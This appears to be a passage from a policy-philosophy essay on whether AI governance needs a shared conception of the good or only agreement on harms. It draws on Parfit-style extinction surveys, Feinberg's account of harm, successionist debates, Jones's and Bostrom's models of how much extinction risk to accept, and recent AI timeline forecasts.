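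The main experiments adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In the basic version, about 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23 per cent said it was greater between the second and third, meaning that they thought extinction was uniquely bad and that the last fifth of the deaths mattered more than the first four fifths.

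The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad varied greatly with the story they were given. It rose to 44 per cent when the victims were zebras rather than humans, and to 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The researchers' explanation is that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, and think about the lost future only when the deaths don't distract them. The share reached 77 per cent when participants were told that the survivors would go on to build a future better than the present in every way.

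These results support the harm-first view in that people with no shared theory mostly agreed that extinction is bad and worse than a catastrophe with survivors. They also weaken it, because how much worse people thought extinction was depended heavily on what they believed the future would contain, with a difference of 54 percentage points between the basic story and the utopian one. A campaign can rely on the agreement if it only wants people to oppose extinction, but to get them to put extinction above every other problem, it needs them to care about the future that would be lost, and so has to say something about what would be good in it.

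*How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, a later paper by Matthew Coleman and colleagues, reports similar findings. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, participants considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved much more money than it gets, but still one important problem among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing it became the highest priority. People can therefore agree that an outcome is terrible and still disagree considerably about how much to give up to avoid it.

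Psychologists have also found that good things in general are more alike than bad ones. In *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, Alex Koch and colleagues (2016) had people arrange words on a screen, with similar meanings closer together. People placed the positive words closer to each other than the negative words. In *Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad*, Hans Alves, Koch and Christian Unkelbach (2017) explain that good qualities often lie in a middle range with bad ones on both sides. For example, a bath can be too hot or too cold, and the comfortable temperatures in between are close together.

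These experiments measure how similar words are to each other, not how much people agree. Everyone could agree completely about a very varied set of evils. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who expects people to agree on evils because evils are simple. If there are more ways for AI to go wrong than to go right, people who oppose "bad outcomes" may have different ones in mind. The greater similarity of good things doesn't support the values-first view much either, because people can find "kind" and "honest" similar without agreeing on what a kind and honest society would do about AI.

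Research on political conflict gives more direct evidence about agreement. Jake Womick and colleagues (2024) found that American liberals and conservatives both care about harm but make different assumptions about who is vulnerable to it. Liberals saw large differences in vulnerability between marginalised and powerful groups, while conservatives saw people as more equally vulnerable. Two voters can therefore oppose harm equally strongly and still disagree about who its victims are. This resembles the disagreement Gert describes over who is protected, but it extends to adults whom everyone regards as protected.

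### Naming a harm without a theory of the good

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known modern definition of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). He started with harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest", where a person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. For criminal law, he added that the setback must also be a wrong. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop has suffered a setback but hasn't been wronged.

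This definition appears to make harm depend on the good, since nobody can tell whether an interest has been set back without knowing what is in a person's interest. Feinberg answered by separating two kinds of interest. Welfare interests are in things people need for almost any plan of life, such as staying alive, being healthy, having a little money and being free from interference. Ulterior interests are in their more distant aims, such as raising a family or writing a novel. A nun and a racing driver have very different ulterior interests, but a lung disease would harm both, and a stranger could tell this without asking about their aims.

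So even here people rely on some theory of the good, but a thin one that includes the means to nearly any life without choosing among lives. Jonas made a similar concession in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), in a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes. He wrote that diagnosing an emergency implies some idea of what would not be one, just as the idea of sickness implies an idea of health. But he made an exception for "a case of extremity". A doctor needs no theory of health to see that a patient has stopped breathing, but may need one to decide whether an unusually shy child has a disorder.

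Recognising an extreme danger is still different from justifying a duty to prevent it. Jonas based the duty to keep humanity in existence on a large metaphysical theory, in which being is better than non-being and the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that this theory, not fear, is the foundation of Jonas's ethics. Most people who want to stay alive don't need the theory, but it becomes necessary when someone seriously asks why humans should continue to exist.

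The law professor Bernard Harcourt raised a different problem in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999). The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill made famous, permits the state to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. In the 1950s and 1960s, liberals used it against laws on sexual morality, which their defenders mostly justified on moral grounds. By the 1990s, Harcourt argued, defenders of restriction were appealing to harm as well. Campaigners said that pornography injured women, and city officials said that loitering and prostitution led to serious crime. Their opponents replied that prohibition also caused harm.

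Once both sides can point to a genuine harm, the harm principle no longer helps, because it covers only whether an activity harms anyone and offers no way to compare harms. Harcourt thought people then have to argue openly about the values they use to compare harms, which they could avoid while only one side was talking about harm.

Both sides of the AI debate warn of harm. People who want to restrict AI warn about extinction and concentrated power. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Andreessen and Bernie Sanders could both accept Burnham's guardrail that AI should be a force for good and not for harm.

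Harcourt's argument is very damaging to a harm-first view that appeals only to "harm" in general, but less so to one that names a specific harm and explains why it outweighs the harms on the other side. People can make that comparison without a complete ranking of outcomes, just as Sen's mountaineers can compare two other peaks without knowing about Everest. If nearly every plausible ranking puts one outcome far below another, people who hold different rankings can act together. Which AI disputes meet this condition is still an open question.

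### Four hard cases

The table separates the part of each dispute that nearly everyone recognises as a harm from the part that depends on a disputed value.

| Case | Nearly everyone accepts as a harm | Depends on a disputed value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Killing everyone now alive | Whether a better successor could make up for the loss of humanity |
| Cures that come late | Early deaths from disease | Whether delaying a cure counts as causing deaths, and whether ageing is something to cure |
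| AI companions | Suicides, and the deception of users | Whether a contented user with few human friends is worse off |
| Legal personhood for AI | Leaving injured people without compensation | Whether AI systems have interests that anyone can harm |

Successionists deny that human extinction would have to be the worst outcome. They usually argue that what makes humans valuable, such as intelligence or conscious experience, isn't tied to the human species. If AI systems could have more of it, a future in which they replaced humans might be better than one in which humans stayed in charge. On this view, preferring humans only because they are human is a prejudice. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats a *New York Times* report that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk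 of this prejudice in a conversation.

Successionists differ about what they would accept. The same page quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through reward), who imagines AI systems taking over and killing everyone, and then asks, "is it so bad?" He thinks it arrogant to expect the human form to last forever. Dan Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, would accept only what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in humanity's place. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He opposes a race to build AI that might lack these qualities, and has called for international governance to prevent such a race.

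Extinction by AI combines at least two events, the killing of the people now alive and the replacement of humanity by something else. Nearly everyone regards the killing as a harm. It defeats every welfare interest anyone has, and even Sutton, in asking how bad it would be, does not deny that the victims would lose something.

Humans could be replaced without anyone being killed. Suppose that over two centuries people freely chose to have fewer children and handed their institutions to AI systems they admired, until the last humans died peacefully of old age. No one would have defeated their welfare interests. Leo XIV would still object, because he holds that humanity must never be replaced, while Faggella might welcome the outcome. Jonas's theory doesn't by itself settle whether this would be wrong. If having purposes is good in itself, a machine with purposes might have that good too, and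 he had to add a separate obligation to keep the "idea of Man" embodied in the world.

The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* argues against building superintelligence soon without relying on humanity's special value. Its authors say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they argue that one built soon might not be conscious, and probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds even if it was. Everyone would die and a wasteland would follow, which is bad by Faggella's standards as well as theirs. Much of the dispute is therefore about a factual question, namely what the successor would be like.

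*Keep the Coalition Large* asks whether humanity should go extinct and give way to something *bleak*, and the last word matters because without it the coalition would lose some members. A successionist who thinks nobody yet knows how to build a worthy successor can support a ban today, but has a reason to oppose a permanent one. Someone who expects almost any superintelligence to be a worthy successor would oppose both. According to the companion page, most people don't share the successionists' objections, so a legislature could easily outvote them. But some of the people who do are leading researchers and executives, who can affect what companies build while the legislature is still deciding.

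If a ban on advanced AI delays a cancer drug by several years, people it would have saved will die. Their deaths are as bad as other deaths, and nobody needs a theory of flourishing to see this. Andreessen calls such deaths a form of murder, which is more contentious because it treats failing to save people as equivalent to killing them.

Gert's moral rules forbid causing harm, and everyone must obey them unless they can justify an exception. Gert treats preventing harm as a moral ideal, which people should follow when they can but don't have to follow all the time. On this view, a company that releases a lethal AI system breaks a rule, but a company that decides not to look for a cure doesn't need to justify that choice. A government that forbids others to look for one does need a justification, because it is interfering with their freedom. It may also have a duty to help, since Gert accepts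 that people in special roles can have such a duty, and protecting public health is part of a government's role. A utilitarian would reject the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, and would compare the number of deaths on each side.

People who agree to compare outcomes by how many people die may still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress. They may disagree even if they agree about what is good and bad, because the same person can fear both a catastrophe and the deaths that slower progress would allow.

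People do disagree about values when the cure is for ageing. Someone who regards ageing as a disease will count nearly every death of an old person as a harm caused by delay, which makes the total harm enormous. Leo XIV would not, given his view of old age. Although Jonas feared human extinction, he argued in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992) that individual mortality is partly a blessing, since it makes room for new people who see the world afresh. Nearly everyone accepts that a death at 30 from leukaemia is a harm, but how harmful they consider a natural death at 95 depends much more on what they think a human life should be.

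Parents in the United States have sued AI companies after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. The companies dispute their responsibility, but everyone agrees that the deaths are terrible. California's legislature was able to act on this part of the problem without deciding what friendship is for. A state law of October 2025 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

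The evidence about ordinary use doesn't settle whether AI companions are harmful. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants largely decided how much to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

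Better studies could establish how AI companions affect people. If companions made users miserable, most of the dispute would end. It would continue if they made users happy and solitary, because whether those users were harmed under Feinberg's definition would depend on whether human company is a welfare interest, which people need whatever their aims, or an ulterior one, which some people can give up without loss. A contented hermit might call it ulterior, but many psychologists and most parents would disagree. A state can require honest labelling and protect children without settling this question, but it would need an answer before banning companions for adults who know what they are using and like it.

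A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court. Companies are already legal persons, so the status doesn't require the ability to feel pain. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused. Critics objected that manufacturers could use it to escape liability. If a delivery robot that owned nothing injured a pedestrian and was the only party legally responsible, the pedestrian would get no compensation. Nearly everyone would consider that a harm, and a legislature can address it by requiring insurance or making the manufacturer pay.

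The dispute is different when people propose personhood for the AI system's own sake. Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that only beings with some kind of wishes, aims or drives have interests, so a beautiful building can be damaged but has no good of its own. On this account, an AI system has interests only if it wants something, rather than just behaving as if it did. If it has none, switching it off harms nobody except perhaps its users, but if it does, a company that runs millions of copies and deletes them when they stop being profitable may be doing vast harm.

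Gert's list can't settle this, because people who agree that death and loss of freedom are harms may disagree about whether the list applies to machines. Some legislatures have acted anyway. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies and courts from recognising AI systems, animals, plants or bodies of water as legal persons.

A law that denies AI systems legal personhood limits what they can own or do, which guards against their using legal rights to gain power over humans. But if AI systems have interests, the law also leaves companies free to harm them. Granting personhood would have the opposite risks, and might be hard to reverse once AI systems owned property and could defend their rights in court. A legislator who only wants to avoid harm therefore faces a serious possible harm either way, and has to decide whose interests count before comparing the two.

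## How much risk to run when all fear the same outcome

People who fear the same outcome can settle some questions without agreeing on anything else. Suppose that three parties of equal size share a parliament and are considering four futures:

- **X:** superintelligence ends disease and ageing, and people live for centuries.
- **Y:** AI does most of the work, and people live ordinary lifespans at leisure.
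- **Z:** people keep AI to limited tools and live much as they do now.
- **C:** superintelligence kills everyone.

| Party | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Longevity | X > Y > Z > C |
| Leisure | Y > Z > X > C |
| Tools | Z > X > Y > C |

If parliament compares the good futures two at a time, X beats Y, because Longevity and Tools both prefer it. Y beats Z with the votes of Longevity and Leisure, and Z beats X with those of Leisure and Tools. The votes run in a circle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever future parliament adopts as its goal, two of the three parties would prefer another. If parliament had to wait for a majority to settle on the best future, it would do nothing until somebody changed their mind.

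Yet every party puts C last. Parliament can therefore vote unanimously to forbid anything that is sure to bring C about, without agreeing on the best future. (Successionists, some of whom deny that extinction must come last, have no party here.)

### The same ranking and opposite votes

Few real projects are sure to end in catastrophe. Take two members of this parliament, Ana and Ben, who both rank X above Z above C. On a scale where X is worth 100 and C is worth 0, Ana values Z at 20 and Ben values it at 90. So Ana finds Z exactly as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of X and an 80 per cent chance of C, while Ben would want a 90 per cent chance of X before he gave up Z.

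If Parliament holds back, the outcome is Z with 99 per cent probability and C with 1 per cent, since somebody might break the ban. If it goes ahead, the outcome is C with probability *p* and otherwise X. Going ahead is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) to both of them.

- For Ana, holding back is worth 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so she prefers to go ahead if *p* is below about 80 per cent.
- For Ben, holding back is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, so he prefers to go ahead only if *p* is below about 11 per cent.

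If Ana and Ben both believe experts who put the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence at 30 per cent, Ana votes to build it and Ben votes to stop it. They accept the same facts, rank the outcomes in the same order and fear the same catastrophe. The same ranking can support opposite policies because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

Ana and Ben disagree about how good life without superintelligence is compared with the life it might bring. This is a disagreement about what is good, so the values-first view is right that harms alone don't decide the vote. But to vote, each of them only has to put a number on that comparison, which requires much less than a theory of flourishing.

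The calculation works for any values, provided that C counts as zero:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value of holding back ÷ value of success)

Two of the best-known attempts to work out how much AI risk is worth taking, one by an economist and one by a philosopher, use versions of this formula.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. To compare the two, he needed to put a monetary value on life. Estimates for the United States put a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

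In his first model, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year for as long as society uses advanced AI, and every year of use carries the same risk of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life (in years of consumption) ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is 6 at first, so society should start. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further wealth, so the left-hand side rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is only 5, so society should never start.

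How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure it with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

With log utility and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and the total risk would be 4 per cent. Two people who agree about the growth and the danger could want to stop 35 years apart, because one of them benefits more from being very rich.

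In Jones's second model, society decides once and takes the whole risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, which he calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate and so double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

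| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, a year with infinite wealth is worth 7. Had incomes otherwise stood still, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. Ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the limit falls by half.

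Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because each changes a person's chance of being alive. This is why the prospect of living to 200 raises the limit from 4.9 to 29 per cent, while going from 10 per cent growth to infinite wealth raises it only from 4.9 to 7.1. A voter who expects AI to cure people should therefore accept much more risk than one who expects it to make them rich. Jones adds that poor people would rationally accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

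He doesn't offer these figures as an answer to whether anyone should shut AI down, and he calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so their limits would be lower. The society in his model also can't wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

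### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience, focuses on waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. His calculations take a "person-affecting" perspective, counting the interests of people alive now but not those of people who might be born later.

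He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. On Ana and Ben's scale, Z's value is then about 3.

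That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The more useful models let society wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table shows the best delay in the basic version, where a year of life counts the same whenever someone lives it. "Safety progress" is the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

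| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, another year of research would lower it by about 2 percentage points. In this model, a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Each person who dies while waiting loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so a year's delay lowers the average person's chance of that life by 2.5 × 0.8, or 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss are about equal, so it's nearly time to launch.

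The death rate in this calculation is too high for short delays. With 170,000 deaths a day among about eight billion people, about 0.75 per cent die each year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the loss from waiting a year would be only 0.6 points, and the wait would clearly be worthwhile. The correction matters less for long delays, because the people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but most of the delays Bostrom recommends are short.

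In Bostrom's models, the best time to launch also depends on values, even when the facts stay fixed. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, society should launch now in the basic version. If people care 3 per cent less about each year further into the future, it should wait 29 years, because distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it should launch now. And if each additional year is worth less to someone who has already had many, it should wait 4.4 years and then launch with a 48 per cent risk of killing everyone.

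In his later models, he assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of them, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also notes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the delay.

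### Replies to Bostrom

Several critics objected to what the calculation leaves out. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the wish to see one's children live favours delay, but the wish to save one's parents favours speed, so the two might roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as the whole truth, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

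Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed anyway. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The next line mentioned that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

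Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the perspective too implausible to be worth modelling. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the whole human future on a slim chance of immortality. He was also confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, even though nobody alive would lose a year of life. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on problems such as nuclear waste, so concern for existing people describes their behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Both can be right, because governments may care less about future people and still care far too much to ignore extinction.

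Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because if a few powerful people controlled the AI, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude. If Ana and Ben valued the result of a failed launch at −100 rather than 0, Ana's limit would fall from 80 to 40 per cent and Ben's from 11 to about 5. People who agree that C is terrible therefore have to agree roughly on how terrible it is.

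In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raised the question of consent. Bostrom's patient presumably decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the world's population. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which he suggests might go too far, so he would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's people. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, many people are closer to Ben than to Ana, and a launch based on the life-expectancy figures would override what they want.

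### Counting future generations

So far Ana and Ben have counted only the people now alive. Suppose they also care about future generations, and each adds 10,000 points to both X and Z for them. For Ana, X is now worth 10,100 and Z is worth 10,020, and her highest acceptable risk drops from 80 per cent to 1.8 per cent. Ben's drops from 11 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The more weight they give the future, the closer both limits get to 1 per cent, which is the risk of catastrophe if parliament holds back. They still disagree about how good life is today, but this hardly affects their votes, because each wants the option that is less likely to end in extinction.

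Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Counting everyone who might ever live, he calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper doesn't retract this, since it leaves the interests of future people for later work.

Jones found, however, that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. When he assumed that AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the extra weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because future people would live longer too and more of them would be alive at any time. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who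 wants the greatest total well-being would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that.

This exception depends on Jones's choice to compare using AI with *never* using it, which means that a society that holds back gives up the longer lives of every future generation. If it could wait 50 years and then build the same technology safely, later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit. The main losers would be people who died in the meantime, and the acceptable risk would again be very low. Someone who cares about the long-term future therefore needs to know whether a pause would end. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban now, hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day.

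### When the disagreement doesn't matter

Someone who holds the harm-first view can accept these calculations and reply that politics often doesn't need them. If Ana and Ben go back to counting only people now alive, they vote differently only when the risk is between about 11 and 80 per cent. If it were 90 per cent, both would vote to hold back, and they could leave the value of Z to the philosophers. (If it were 5 per cent, both would vote to build.)

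Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is close to 100 per cent. If they are right, even Bostrom's basic model supports restraint. Bostrom finds that, with a starting risk of 99 per cent, society should wait about 16 years if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, and should never launch if it doesn't improve at all. Much of his disagreement with them is therefore about facts, though they also want a ban with no time limit.

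Other estimates of the risk fall in the range where values do affect the decision. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 or 3, a 10 per cent risk is too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans. A legislature that relied on that figure would have to decide how much a longer life is worth.

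People with different limits can also agree on a step that lowers the risk while giving up little. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 30 per cent risk, and that a year of testing would reduce this to 20 per cent but make success worth 99 instead of 100. Building now is worth 70 to both Ana and Ben, and building after the tests is worth 0.8 × 99, or 79.2. This comparison doesn't depend on Z, so both prefer testing first to building now, and both can support a law that requires the tests. They will disagree again when the tests are over, because 79.2 is far above what Ana gets from holding back and well below what Ben gets.

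Bostrom's recommendations allow for this kind of agreement. In one of his models, a usable system is five years away and safety research speeds up when it arrives. The best pause at that point is about nine months if the starting risk is 20 per cent, and 16 months if it is 50 per cent. Someone who wants a much longer halt could support that pause as a minimum. Bostrom would ask how a government planned to enforce it, since a badly designed pause might move the work to less careful developers or into secret military projects.

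Three kinds of evidence would help show whether a society is in one of these easier cases. The most direct is a comparison of the estimated risk with the highest risk each party would accept. Each party could publish its limit before seeing new estimates, so that it couldn't adjust the limit to suit its policy. If even the lowest credible estimate was above the highest limit, every party would have a reason to hold back. An average estimate wouldn't be enough, because a party that wanted to build could reasonably trust the more optimistic experts.

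Deciding whether to delay briefly requires evidence of how quickly safety improves. At a risk of 10 per cent, researchers would have to remove about 22 per cent of the remaining risk each year to justify waiting under Bostrom's assumed death rate. Under the present death rate, they would have to remove only about 7 per cent. Repeated tests of the same system could show whether they were making that much progress, if the tests could detect the failures that matter. Bostrom's model with testing leads to a similar policy, in which the launch date depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance.

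It would also help to know how much of X people can have without superintelligence. If more limited AI systems could cure most cancers and slow ageing, Ana might raise her value for Z from 20 to 80 without changing her mind about what makes a life good. Her limit would then fall from 80 per cent to about 21. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could justify a much longer delay, though he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

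## What waiting for agreement would cost, and how long it might take

Ana and Ben had time to compare their options because nobody in their example built anything while they were thinking. Real companies keep working while citizens argue about values. People who hold the harm-first view therefore claim that the most dangerous decisions will come before any society could agree on a conception of the good. They also claim that people can stop a disaster more easily than they can agree on what to want.

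### When AI might outdo its makers

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down by much.

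The first milestone matters because AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, which may do the research even faster. In one simple model the group cites, this loop leads to superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep it going.

The group's main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to data inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent. They extrapolated from the new estimate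 in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November by the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the November forecasts. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, and they couldn't determine why their earlier model had been so far off. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the acceleration unsurprising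 but accepts that the estimates could be wrong, the research could hit a bottleneck, or the results could matter less than people expect.

The group has also changed its mind before, in both directions. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the group pushed back its dates for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding during 2025, and two of its members brought the dates forward again in early 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they revised that figure to about 75 per cent. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The large revision came less than three months later, and forecasts that change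 this much in so short a time could change back.

Many experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, had a median of 2047.

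These slower forecasters have a poor recent record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. But 18 months is a short test, and forecasters who underestimated progress over that period may still be right that AI will take decades to replace every kind of expert.

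Even the slower forecast leaves little time for a long debate. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough method, gives AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. A society that needed 30 years to agree on a conception of the good would finish in 2056, when the chance that AGI had already arrived would be close to 50 per cent. On the November forecasts, a two-year debate could be too long.

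### Postponing a vote

If a parliament postpones a vote on AI limits for two years while a commission asks the public what kind of future it wants, it in effect permits companies to carry on in the meantime. The delay would be neutral only if the companies also stopped during those two years.

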